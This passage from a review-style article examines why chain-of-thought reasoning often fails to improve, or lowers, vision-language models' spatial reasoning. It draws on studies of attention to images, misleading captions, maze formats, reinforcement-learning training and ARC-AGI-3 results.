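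Some of that fall happens simply because the written text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over $N$ image tokens, $T$ question tokens and $n$ written tokens, the image's share would be $N/(N+T+n)$. With 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, that share is 91% at the start and 32% after 2,000 written tokens, even though the model still gives image and text tokens equal weight. Real attention is far from even, but a falling share alone doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the image.

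Attention to the image may also decline because the model has already extracted the information it needs. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of written tokens and then declines. It treats image tokens as increasingly redundant later in the reasoning and suggests that models may not need to keep them all. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found a similar rise and decline but calls it forgetting, and proposes training models to keep attending to the image. It also found that when models did attend to the image, they attended to the relevant parts. The two papers largely agree on the measurements but disagree on whether the decline is harmful.

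Measuring attention can't settle that disagreement, and Jin and colleagues' attention maps come from mathematics and logic problems, which may require less looking at the picture than questions about a cluttered room. A better test is to change either the text or the picture while keeping the other the same, and see which one the answer matches.

### False captions, false thoughts and swapped pictures

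In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) added false text to five sets of spatial questions and tested five reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including Vision-R1 and ViGoRL. In one condition, they put a false caption before the question. In another, they began the model's reasoning with a false statement and let it continue from there. For a question about where a cat is in relation to a sofa, the paper's supplementary material gives the caption "This is an image where the cat is to the left of the sofa". The false thought makes the same claim, worded as if the model had just observed it.

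Both changes lowered accuracy substantially, even though the input always included the correct image. Adding a few words of doubt, such as "but I could be wrong", recovered part of the loss. True captions and true thoughts raised accuracy in the same way. After a false thought, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker gave the correct option almost no probability, but much of it returned when Zhao and colleagues added "but". The models therefore still had the information from the image, but the text led them away from it.

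A model could reasonably give some weight to a user's caption, since it is a kind of testimony. A false thought is closer to what the view describes, because the misleading sentence is in the model's own chain. False thoughts also seem harder to resist. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on examples of both, accuracy with false captions came close to normal, but accuracy with false thoughts improved less.

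Two other results from the study count against the view. Several models reached the right answer after a false thought even though the rest of their reasoning supported a different option, and the models that resisted false thoughts best did this most often. In those cases the answer still matched the image although the written reasoning did not. Zhao and colleagues also tried suppressing the reasoning by inserting a short, empty thought. If writing steadily weakened these models' grasp of the image, they should have done better without it. Across the 25 combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest gains, of 5 and 6 points, were on the smallest set, which has about 310 questions.

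OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two Gemini models lost less accuracy than the open models did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. They often detected the conflict between caption and picture, but sometimes reinterpreted the picture to fit the caption, as when one called a cooler a "bucket". Models therefore vary a lot in how easily false text misleads them, and the problem may mostly affect smaller open models.

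Zhao and colleagues also added an "I'm not sure" option to the unaltered questions. Vision-R1 chose it 0.6% of the time and ViGoRL 8.1%. When given a grey image, Vision-R1 chose "cannot determine" 7.3% of the time and ViGoRL 31.0%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect these results if the grey-image test partly measures a general reluctance to abstain.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model reason its way to an answer about one image, then replaced the image with a similar one that has a different answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. Across 800 image pairs and 15 open models, accuracy on the new image was up to 60 percentage points lower than when models answered about it from scratch. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%.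 Thinking versions lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. The 32B Qwen3-VL model lost 48.3 points in its thinking version and 17.9 in its ordinary version.

The models did about equally well on the new images and the originals when they saw each one separately, so the new images weren't too hard. When the user asked Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking in a new turn to look again, it recovered to 85.4%, with the same long reasoning still in its input. Attention to the image rose substantially after the user's instruction but only slightly after the model's own sentence about checking. Long reasoning therefore doesn't stop a model from seeing the image, but the model often fails to look again unless someone asks it to.

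This is the strongest evidence that models rely on their earlier written steps when they produce later ones. It shows less about ordinary use, where the text and the picture match, so a model that trusts its earlier description will usually be right. The images also came from tests of mathematics and academic subjects, so the size of the effect on spatial questions is unknown.

### What kind of error the models make

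Yang and colleagues collected 163 wrong answers by Gemini 1.5 Pro on VSI-Bench, had the model explain each one step by step, and sorted the errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning, which covers mistakes about distance, size or direction, and failures to switch from the camera's viewpoint to a fixed layout of the room. The rest came from misidentified objects and from faulty logic or language. If losing touch with the image were the main problem, most of the errors ought to be about what is in the picture.

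One of the examples suggests almost the opposite of losing touch with the image. The model had to work out which way to turn when walking from a door to a bed and then towards a window. It answered "right" because the camera turned right at that point in the video, but someone walking that route would turn left. The model had followed the video closely but mistook the camera's movement for the walker's.

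The 71% figure is fairly precise, with a sampling margin of about 7 points either way for 163 errors. What the explanations reveal is less certain, because Gemini wrote them only when asked, after giving its answers. Yang and colleagues point out that this differs from CoT. Such explanations may be plausible but have little connection to how the model reached its answers. They are also written reasoning about a video, so they could lose touch with it in the way this view describes.

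The categories are also hard to separate. In one explanation, Gemini estimated the distance between a table and a sofa from about seven floor planks, assuming each was half a metre wide. A reader can't tell whether the model counted the planks correctly, miscounted them or made them up. A reviewer could classify the error as poor reasoning about distance, but if the model invented the count, the error would be a loss of grounding. The sample also leaned towards severe mistakes, because it included every wrong multiple-choice answer but only the worse half of the numerical ones.

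The biggest limitation is that these errors came from direct answers, which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave without writing any reasoning, while the view concerns what happens when a model writes reasoning first. The analysis is good evidence that the model had trouble with space apart from any drift in its text, but it does little to explain why CoT lowered its scores on object and room sizes. A sample of errors that the model made only under CoT, with the chain compared line by line against the video, would be much more informative.

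### Failures with no image to lose

This view can't explain failures on mazes that the model receives purely as text. CoT didn't help Gemini-2.5-Flash with character grids, which involve no image. One could broaden the view to say that written reasoning loses touch with its input in any format. The paths that ran through walls towards the goal do look as if the model favored plausible guesses over the facts of the maze. But the same model did far better with adjacency lists, and its reasoning could lose touch with those too, so the broader view alone can't account for the gap between the formats.

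Drift does not easily explain errors that come before it, even in image tasks. Anole-7B gave wrong hole coordinates on the frozen lakes at the very start of its chain, when attention to the image should be near its highest. Longer reasoning should also make drift worse, yet turning on thinking more than doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score on visual puzzles. If that model does drift from the image in longer chains, the extra steps still help it more than the drift hurts.

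## The view that verbal reasoning works once the problem is in symbols

Another explanation starts from the gap between maze formats. On this view, CoT is a way of carrying out symbolic steps, such as sums, deductions or moves in a search. A spatial problem given in symbols requires only such steps. If the problem is given as a drawing or photograph, the model must first translate it into symbols, and written steps help little with that. If this is right, CoT should succeed when the layout is given as a list of connections and the search is short. It should fail when the model has to work out the connections itself, or when the search is long enough for mistakes to accumulate.

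### Planning and execution

The claim that CoT helps mainly with symbolic work comes from Sprague and colleagues. They call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural, widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Some function $f$ then turns the question $q$ into a symbolic expression $S$, and a solver gets the answer $\hat{a}$ from $S$:

$$S = f(q), \qquad \hat{a} = \text{solve}(S)$$

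In their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, the gains followed this line closely. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. They also comment on one spatial task with a large gain, BIG-bench Navigate, in which the model follows a list of moves. It relies heavily on counting steps, which is arithmetic. (The ring-navigation test, where ordinary CoT did as well as drawing maps, is similar.)

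To see which stage CoT helps with, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or outside software ran it. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many datasets. Working through the plan step by step mattered more, and running it in outside software gave the best results in most settings. The researchers conclude that CoT is a poor but universal substitute for a symbolic solver.

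In a maze, $f$ means working out which cells connect, and the solver does the search. An adjacency list already is $S$, so the model only has to search it, whereas with a character grid it must compute $f$ first. The definition alone doesn't imply a difference in performance between the two formats, because the maze is equally symbolic in both. The view also depends on models being bad at computing $f$ from a character grid.

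Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models for the final answer only. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of mathematics questions, and most of those longer replies contained reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers started the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, the gain from CoT on competition mathematics was 2.7 points over answers that were only requested to be direct, and 16.0 points over forced direct answers. Published studies may therefore underestimate the gains in mathematics. On HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain was only 0.7 points, which fits the original claim.

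Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, model a problem as $T$ noisy steps between states and ask how many examples an idealised solver needs to learn the steps by counting. If every step follows the same rule, an example with its working shown gives $T$ observations of that rule, so the solver needs only about $1/T$ as many examples. If each step follows a different rule, that reduction disappears. Noise also makes direct answers harder to learn. If there are two states and each step goes the right way 90% of the time, the right state leads the wrong one by 0.8 in probability after one step, but by only $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$ after eight. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, so eight steps require about 23 times as many as one.

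Maze search looks like the favourable case because each step applies the same rule. But the theory is about learning from examples in the prompt, so it's only a loose guide to a model that searches without examples.

### Breadth-first search on the 3×3 maze

Breadth-first search takes the cells it has reached in the order it reached them. It expands each one, which means looking up its neighbours and adding any that are new to the end of a queue. These are the steps for the 3×3 maze used earlier:

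| Step | Cell expanded | New cells | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | (0,1), (1,0) | (0,1), (1,0) |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,2), (1,1) | (1,0), (0,2), (1,1) |
| 3 | (1,0) | (2,0) | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) |
| 4 | (0,2) | (1,2) | (1,1), (2,0), (1,2) |
| 5 | (1,1) | (2,1) | (2,0), (1,2), (2,1) |
| 6 | (2,0) | none | (1,2), (2,1) |
| 7 | (1,2) | none | (2,1) |
| 8 | (2,1) | (2,2), the goal | |

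The search expands eight cells before it reaches the goal. To recover the route, the model looks up where each cell first appeared. The search reached (2,2) from (2,1), (2,1) from (1,1), (1,1) from (0,1), and (0,1) from the start. If the passage between (2,1) and (2,2) were missing, the queue would be empty after step 8, which would prove the goal unreachable.

The written record can be short. A line such as "from (0,1): (0,2), (1,1)" shows which cells the search has reached and from where, and the order of the lines gives the queue. If the model fails to track which cells it has reached, it can go round a loop or expand cells twice.

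An $n \times n$ maze takes at most $n^2 - 1$ expansions, which is 8 for this maze, 24 for a 5×5 maze and 80 for a 9×9 one. At roughly 15 tokens per line, the expansions take up to about 360 tokens for 5×5 and 1,200 for 9×9. Each lookup also gets harder as the maze grows, because the model has to find every mention of a cell in a longer list of passages. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 passages, and a 9×9 one has 80.

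### Four models, five sizes, two formats

Li and colleagues generated 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and goal at opposite corners, and gave each maze to the models in both formats. They used three prompts. The plain prompt described the task and the output format. The CoT prompt told the model to analyse the maze, consider different routes, choose the shortest valid one and check it for walls before answering. The third prompt asked for the path first, then an explanation. Each cell below gives the percentage of mazes solved from adjacency lists, followed by the percentage solved from character grids.

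| Model and prompt | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, plain | 8 / 34 | 6 / 34 | 6 / 16 | 8 / 14 | 2 / 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, CoT | 86 / 34 | 78 / 28 | 80 / 16 | 52 / 16 | 42 / 14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, path first | 78 / 30 | 84 / 30 | 72 / 16 | 38 / 14 | 36 / 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5, plain | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5, CoT | 78 / 26 | 74 / 34 | 60 / 8 | 26 / 14 | 24 / 14 |
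| Claude-Haiku-4.5, path first | 74 / 32 | 66 / 24 | 42 / 14 | 26 / 12 | 24 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, plain | 14 / 16 | 6 / 10 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, CoT | 74 / 30 | 68 / 26 | 40 / 14 | 28 / 14 | 24 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, path first | 80 / 12 | 54 / 8 | 44 / 6 | 26 / 6 | 26 / 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain | 32 / 32 | 20 / 32 | 22 / 16 | 14 / 16 | 10 / 10 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoT | 30 / 32 | 28 / 28 | 24 / 16 | 14 / 18 | 8 / 12 |
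| GPT-5-mini, path first | 16 / 38 | 10 / 30 | 12 / 14 | 12 / 20 | 6 / 10 |

With 50 mazes per score, two scores can differ by almost 20 points by chance, but the main differences are much larger. On 5×5 lists, CoT raised Gemini's score from 8% to 86%, Claude's from 0% to 78% and DeepSeek's from 14% to 74%. On 5×5 grids, it didn't help Gemini and raised Claude's score only from 0% to 26%. GPT-5-mini's scores hardly changed in either format. Without CoT, Gemini did better on grids than on lists, so the list format helps when the model writes out a search, rather than being easier in general.

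The best CoT score on lists fell to 42% at 9×9, partly because the search is longer. If a model gets each expansion right with the same probability $p$, it solves an $n×n$ maze with probability about $p^{\,n^2-1}$. Gemini's 86% at 5×5 gives $p \approx 0.994$, which predicts about 60% at 9×9. The same calculation predicts 44% for Claude, which scored 24%. Both models fell further than a constant error rate implies, as one would expect if each lookup becomes less reliable in a longer list.

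Adding solved examples to the prompt changed scores less than CoT did. With three examples, plain-prompt scores on 5×5 lists rose from 8% to 32% for Gemini and from 14% to 48% for DeepSeek, but stayed at 0% for Claude. With CoT, adding the same three examples left each model's score on 5×5 lists about the same, and DeepSeek's score on 6×6 lists fell from 68% to 44%.

### Exact matches and silent reasoning

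Li and colleagues counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched their reference path. Their mazes are supposed to contain loops, because after carving each maze they opened extra passages at random, with a setting of 0.2. If that means each remaining wall had a 20% chance of opening, a 5×5 maze has about three extra passages and a 9×9 maze about thirteen. Loops can create two equally short routes, and the scoring accepts only one. They also create valid longer routes. The project's website, *SpatialBench*, gives the task as finding the shortest path, but the paper itself sometimes asks only for a valid one. (The one maze whose passages the paper prints has no loops, and no route from its marked start to its marked goal, so a passage may have dropped out of the printed list.)

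Ties can't explain the gap between formats, because the mazes were the same in both. Gemini matched the reference on 86% of the 5×5 mazes, so ties lowered its score there by at most 14 percentage points. Exact matching could still lower scores more on the grids if models answered them with valid but longer paths, though most of the wrong paths that Li and colleagues describe ran through walls.

With CoT, all four models' grid scores were between 26% and 34% at 5×5 and between 10% and 14% at 9×9. Gemini and GPT-5-mini scored about the same without it. Four models from four companies are unlikely to agree so closely unless something in the mazes or the scoring limits the result. For example, a drawing needs extra rows and columns for the walls, so a model that answered in the drawing's coordinates would never match a reference path written in cell coordinates. Li and colleagues don't report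 checking for this.

The plain-prompt scores also look too low to be explained by poor reasoning alone. Claude scored zero in nine of its ten combinations of size and format, including the small grids where Gemini got a third right. Its replies were more likely unusable, in which case the jump from 0% to 78% overstates how much CoT improved its search. The path-first results also suggest this. That prompt raised the list scores of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek almost as much as CoT did, although Wei and colleagues found that reasoning after the answer doesn't help. But the models may have searched before writing the path, despite the instruction.

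Li and colleagues mention no setting that limits GPT-5-mini's hidden reasoning, so it probably reasoned under every prompt. That would explain why the CoT prompt added nothing, but not why the scores were low, since a model that searches silently should do well under every prompt. In the separate test with repeated questions, GPT-5-mini answered every question about distances in 5×5 mazes correctly from the same kind of list, so it could evidently search those mazes. Something else must have kept its path score near 30%, and the paper doesn't identify it.

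Other tests show that some models can solve mazes drawn in text. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) put ten 10×10 mazes in the prompt. Half the cells were walls, routes took at least 15 steps, and any valid path counted as correct. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved all ten mazes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 solved one each, and three smaller models solved none, so accepting any valid path did little for models that don't reason at length. In *MazeEval* (2025), which has five mazes per size, OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15, while most of the other six models failed completely by 9×9.

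Ghandi and colleagues then gave the weaker models a tool that returns a cell's open neighbours, marks the cell as visited and supplies straight-line distances to the goal. With it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each solved all ten mazes, GPT-4o-mini solved eight and GPT-4o six, though the smallest model still solved none. This fits the symbolic view, since the other models could choose moves well enough once the tool did the lookups. It also fits the view that chains lack a record of state, because the tool kept one.

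### Mazes from pictures

The view also makes a prediction about images: a model that can turn a picture of a maze into symbols should then be able to search it in words. *From Pixels to BFS* tests this with 110 mazes drawn as pixel art, from 5×5 to 20×20 cells, some with no route at all. The model has to state whether a route exists, give the shortest length and list the moves. All of these have to be right, and the scoring accepts any of up to 50 stored shortest paths. Alberto Rodríguez Salgado, the author, varied how much reasoning each model could do. These are the numbers solved out of 100, leaving out the ten 20×20 mazes:

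| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79 on its default setting. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 solved all eight nearly empty mazes with reasoning off, so they could read the grid. On the next 15 mazes, where walls filled a quarter of the cells, GPT-5.4 solved one and GPT-5.5 solved two. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 also wrongly found a route in 25 of 28 mazes that had none, compared with 6 of 28 on the medium setting. This fits the search account, since a model can only establish that no route exists by checking every cell it can reach.

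The Claude models could search a maze but often failed to read it correctly from an image. In their visible reasoning, they typed the maze out row by row, then tried paths and backed up when they hit a wall. Their transcriptions were often wrong. Opus 4.6, for example, read one 8×8 maze as 10×10 and searched the wrong grid. On a low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 mazes from images and Opus 4.7 solved 31. When Rodríguez Salgado gave them the correct grids as text at the same setting, they solved 80 and 90.

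This result also counts against a simple reading of the maze-format gap. Sonnet and Opus received mazes of up to 13×13 as text grids, with symbols for walls and open cells, and solved most of them. Newer models can apparently work out $f$ from a character grid, even if the four models that Li and colleagues tested could not.

In another experiment, models received instructions to trace the route by eye, without converting the maze into a grid or searching step by step. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes under this prompt and 19 under the usual one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 typed out the rows despite the instructions.

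Rodríguez Salgado concludes that high accuracy on a visual planning task doesn't imply human-like spatial understanding. He argues that the models brute-force the maze in words. GPT-5.5 on low reasoning used 1,096 tokens per solved maze, and Gemini 3 Flash used 15,171. GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of 10 mazes at the 20×20 size, where the search gets long.

Parts of this are weaker than the transcription result. Only the Claude models showed their working, so the claim that GPT-5.5 searches the same way is an inference from token counts. "Brute force" also seems a harsh term for using 1,096 tokens. A 9×9 maze with a quarter of its cells as walls has about 61 open cells, and transcribing it tersely and running a breadth-first search would take roughly 1,000 tokens.

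Scoring may explain some of the six failures on 20×20 mazes. In three of them, GPT-5.5 gave the right length for the shortest path, but its moves matched none of the stored paths. The benchmark stores at most 50 shortest paths per maze, and a large maze with a few open patches can have hundreds, so some of those answers may have been correct. Two of the other failures were replies that hit the 8,192-token limit. By the same rough count of 15 tokens per cell, a concise search of a 20×20 maze would need no more than about 4,000 tokens, so the model hit the limit because its search was wordy.

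### Spatial reasoning, or a way round it

Whether transcribing a maze and searching it counts as spatial reasoning depends partly on what solving a maze requires. A route through a maze depends only on which cells connect. Any correct method has to establish that, and breadth-first search is a standard way for a computer to do it. On this view, a model that finds the shortest path has solved the spatial problem, and the only objection is that it was slow. The comparison with people is also weak, because Rodríguez Salgado didn't time anyone and lists human timings as future work.

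The argument for calling it a workaround is that the method makes no use of space. The adjacency list for the 3×3 maze would pose the same problem if its cells were named after nine cities. A person looking at the drawing can use distance and direction, for example to see that a whole corner is a dead end, but a model working through the list can ignore both. Replacing the coordinates with arbitrary names would be an easy test. If accuracy didn't change, the model would not be using the geometry. Neither of the two maze studies tried this.

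A model's written search steps may also not reflect an actual search. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, each with a full written trace of A*, a search that tries the most promising cells first. The model solved 80% of new mazes of the same type. On grids with no walls, the easiest possible problems, it produced a valid route in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. The length of its traces matched the length of a real A* search only loosely, and on some types of maze not at all. The model had learned what traces look like for one kind of maze, and this didn't carry over to other kinds. Because it was small and trained only on mazes, large general models may do better, but their traces need the same kind of checking.

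The view's main weakness is that putting a problem into symbols doesn't always help. For example, GPT-5.1 scored lower when Rajpal and colleagues gave it the list of relations. The limit on search length is also rising. GPT-5.4 scored 99% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of problems in a two-dimensional grid world, and the company has archived the benchmark.

Questions about photographs fit this view less well than mazes do. Sprague and colleagues treat the distinction between symbolic and non-symbolic problems as a spectrum, and a question about a cluttered room is well towards the non-symbolic end. A model can write down coordinates for the sofa and the door and compute with them, but it has to estimate those coordinates first, and there is no accepted procedure for doing so. The view explains why CoT adds little on such questions, since most of the difficulty comes before there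 are any symbolic steps to carry out, but it doesn't explain why CoT sometimes makes the answers worse.

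## The view that training and prompts are at fault

The losses from CoT may come from the particular models and prompts that researchers tested, and have little to do with verbal reasoning itself. On this view, models learn how to reason during training, and developers have mostly evaluated that reasoning on mathematics. When given a photograph, a model uses methods that suit equations, and a prompt unlike those in its training may produce a reply that researchers can't score. If this view is right, the losses should differ between models and shrink as developers train on spatial problems.

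### Eight reasoning models and their backbone

The main evidence comes from Kancheti and colleagues, who tested eight open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The base model averaged 62.68% over the thirteen benchmarks when it answered directly. Seven of the eight scored lower than the base model when given their own reasoning prompts, including ViGoRL and TreeVGR, two models trained specifically for spatial tasks.

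The "seven of eight" count makes the result sound worse than it is. ThinkLite scored 0.07 points below the backbone and GThinker 0.16 below, while Vision-G1, the only model to beat the backbone, scored 0.58 above it. Differences below about 1.7 points on this average could easily be chance, so all three results are ties.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the reasoning models have had extra training and write out their steps. Kancheti and colleagues ran each model with the direct prompt as well, so the gap splits into two parts. If $B$ is the backbone's direct score and $R$ a reasoning model's score, then

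$$R_{\text{CoT}} - B = (R_{\text{direct}} - B) + (R_{\text{CoT}} - R_{\text{direct}})$$

The first part is the change that training made to direct answers, and the second is the effect of the reasoning prompt.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Gap to backbone | From training | From the reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | +0.58 | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| ThinkLite | 62.61 | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
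| GThinker | 62.52 | −0.16 | −23.30 | +23.14 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11 | −1.57 | −0.08 | −1.49 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99 | −1.69 | −0.50 | −1.19 |
| ViGoRL | 60.68 | −2.00 | −0.16 | −1.84 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86 | −3.82 | −3.08 | −0.74 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88 | −15.80 | −14.84 | −0.96 |

GThinker's result is a formatting artifact. Of the other models, only Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision clearly got worse through training, so they are the strongest evidence for blaming it. The other five were about as accurate as the backbone when answering directly, so training neither improved nor reduced their spatial accuracy.

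Training to reason may even have reduced the harm from CoT prompting. The backbone loses 3.0 points when it gets a CoT prompt. Excluding GThinker, the reasoning models lose 0.85 points on average, and six of the eight beat the backbone's CoT score of 59.68. However, some of these models may have reasoned under both prompts.

Some real gains don't show up in the averages. On MindCube, TreeVGR scored 44.3% and the backbone 35.1%. But TreeVGR lost almost as much on the depth and distance questions of CV-Bench, where it scored 75.2% and the backbone 83.8%. ViGoRL was trained on 32,000 questions from a spatial training set called SAT, yet on SAT-Real, one of the thirteen benchmarks, it scored 58.4% and the backbone 63.1%. That gap is only about seven questions out of 150, but there's no sign that the training carried over to the benchmark.

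### What a reward for correct answers teaches

The papers that introduced these models often test them on mathematics. Kancheti and colleagues list the test sets for six of the models, and four of the six include a mathematics benchmark. The R1-Onevision paper used only mathematics benchmarks. The training data was more varied and included some spatial material for every model except Vision-R1.

Vision-R1 shows how training could produce a model that reasons fluently but perceives images poorly. The paper converted images into text descriptions, gave these to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, and used the resulting reasoning chains as 200,000 training examples. Because those chains reason about an existing description, they contain no practice at checking an image. The model then went through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, mostly from mathematics and geometry datasets.

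The usual algorithm for that last stage is GRPO, which has the model write a group of replies to the same question and scores each one. The reward $r_i$ is typically 1 for a correct final answer, plus a bonus for the right format. Each reply's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If six of eight replies are correct, a correct one gets +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, nothing changes. (Vision-G1's developers threw out questions that the model answered correctly less than 20% or more than 80% of the time.)

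This reward doesn't depend on the intermediate reasoning. That matters less in a long calculation, where a false step usually ruins the final number. But if the question is whether a cup is to the left or right of a laptop, a chain that invents both positions is right half the time, and then gets the same reward as a chain that describes them correctly. The reward is therefore a much weaker guide to good reasoning on spatial questions with few options. This is an inference from how the algorithm works. The eight-model comparison can't isolate the effect, because the models differed in training data and methods as well as in rewards (ViGoRL's had an extra term for writing coordinates in the right format, and TreeVGR's had one for locating the right regions of the image). Kancheti and colleagues propose rewards that check each step against the image.

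### One prompt, 23 points

GThinker's collapse is the clearest case of a prompt producing a false result. Its training prompt asks for reasoning inside one pair of tags, each visual clue inside another pair, and a consistency check before the answer. When Kancheti and colleagues replaced this with the plain direct prompt, the model's average score fell from 62.52% to 39.38%. When asked which of two items was larger, it wrote a marker that normally opens a call to an outside tool, then blank lines until it reached its output limit.

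If GThinker's usable replies were as accurate as usual, about 37% of its replies must have been unusable. This drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that GThinker needs to reason to locate objects. It could still mislead anyone who averages over models, because the reasoning prompt appears to add 2.15 points across all eight models but lowers the average by 0.85 points when GThinker is excluded.

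### Long chains and lost answers

Kancheti and colleagues also compared the length of the models' reasoning. GPT-5-mini, which CoT didn't hurt, wrote about 350 characters of reasoning per question. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600 and often looped or second-guessed itself ("wait", "let me reconsider"). They suggest that shorter chains give a model fewer chances to invent visual details.

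Their own results give this little support. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost only 0.64 points with the CoT prompt, less than the older Qwen models did. It is a thinking model, so it probably reasoned at length under the direct prompt too. The 350-character figure for GPT-5-mini excludes any hidden reasoning.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied chain length more carefully in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut each chain after every line and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far, which shows when a correct answer first appears and whether the model keeps it. They use "harmful overthinking" for cases where a model reaches the correct answer but ends with a wrong one. The five models included ThinkLite and VL-Rethinker. The six benchmarks covered diagrams, mathematics and general questions about images, but none tested spatial reasoning.

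Models could often give the right answer before writing any reasoning. On questions about diagrams, VL-Rethinker had the right answer at some point on 90.7% of questions but finished with it on only 83.6%, so it abandoned a correct answer on 7.1%. For other combinations of model and benchmark, this figure ranged from 3.9% to over 20%. A judge model classified most of the errors that led to these losses as faulty logic or new misreadings of the image, and few as arithmetic mistakes.

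Some of those correct answers must be luck. A model that guesses afresh among four options at five points has a 76% chance of being right at least once. But if luck explained most of the effect, the effect should be strongest on multiple-choice questions, and Caldarella and colleagues found 11% harmful overthinking on those and 24% on free-answer questions.

Shortening the chains didn't help. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each model once its answer had stayed the same for five lines, which cut the average chain from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that harmful overthinking, where a model reaches the correct answer and then loses it, rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. That rise is hard to accept. Adding the overthinking rate to the accuracy gives the share of questions the model ever had right, which is 76.6% for the full chains and 82.7% for the shortened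 ones. A shortened chain can't contain a correct answer that the full chain lacks, so the second set of figures must come from different runs or a different way of counting. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on the overthinking figures. DualMind-VLM, whose developers trained it to choose when to reason, fared a little better. Its chains were half as long as VL-Rethinker's, with nearly the same accuracy and 8.6% harmful overthinking against 11.1%.

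Overthinking also can't explain why CoT helps so little on spatial tasks, because it happens on tasks where CoT works well. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the text model Qwen3 lost a correct answer 33.3% of the time, but CoT still raised its score from 25.0% to 58.3%.

### Whether current models still break down

If the problem lies in particular models, better ones should not have it. The most striking evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Models receive each frame as text, so the task resembles reading a character grid that changes after every move. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so it is stricter than a count of games solved. OpenAI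 estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

At the launch in March, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*. The scores then rose as follows:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
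| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

A harness is the software that passes a model its input and keeps its output between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2% for the same model on the standard harness, so the higher score presumably comes from an adapter.

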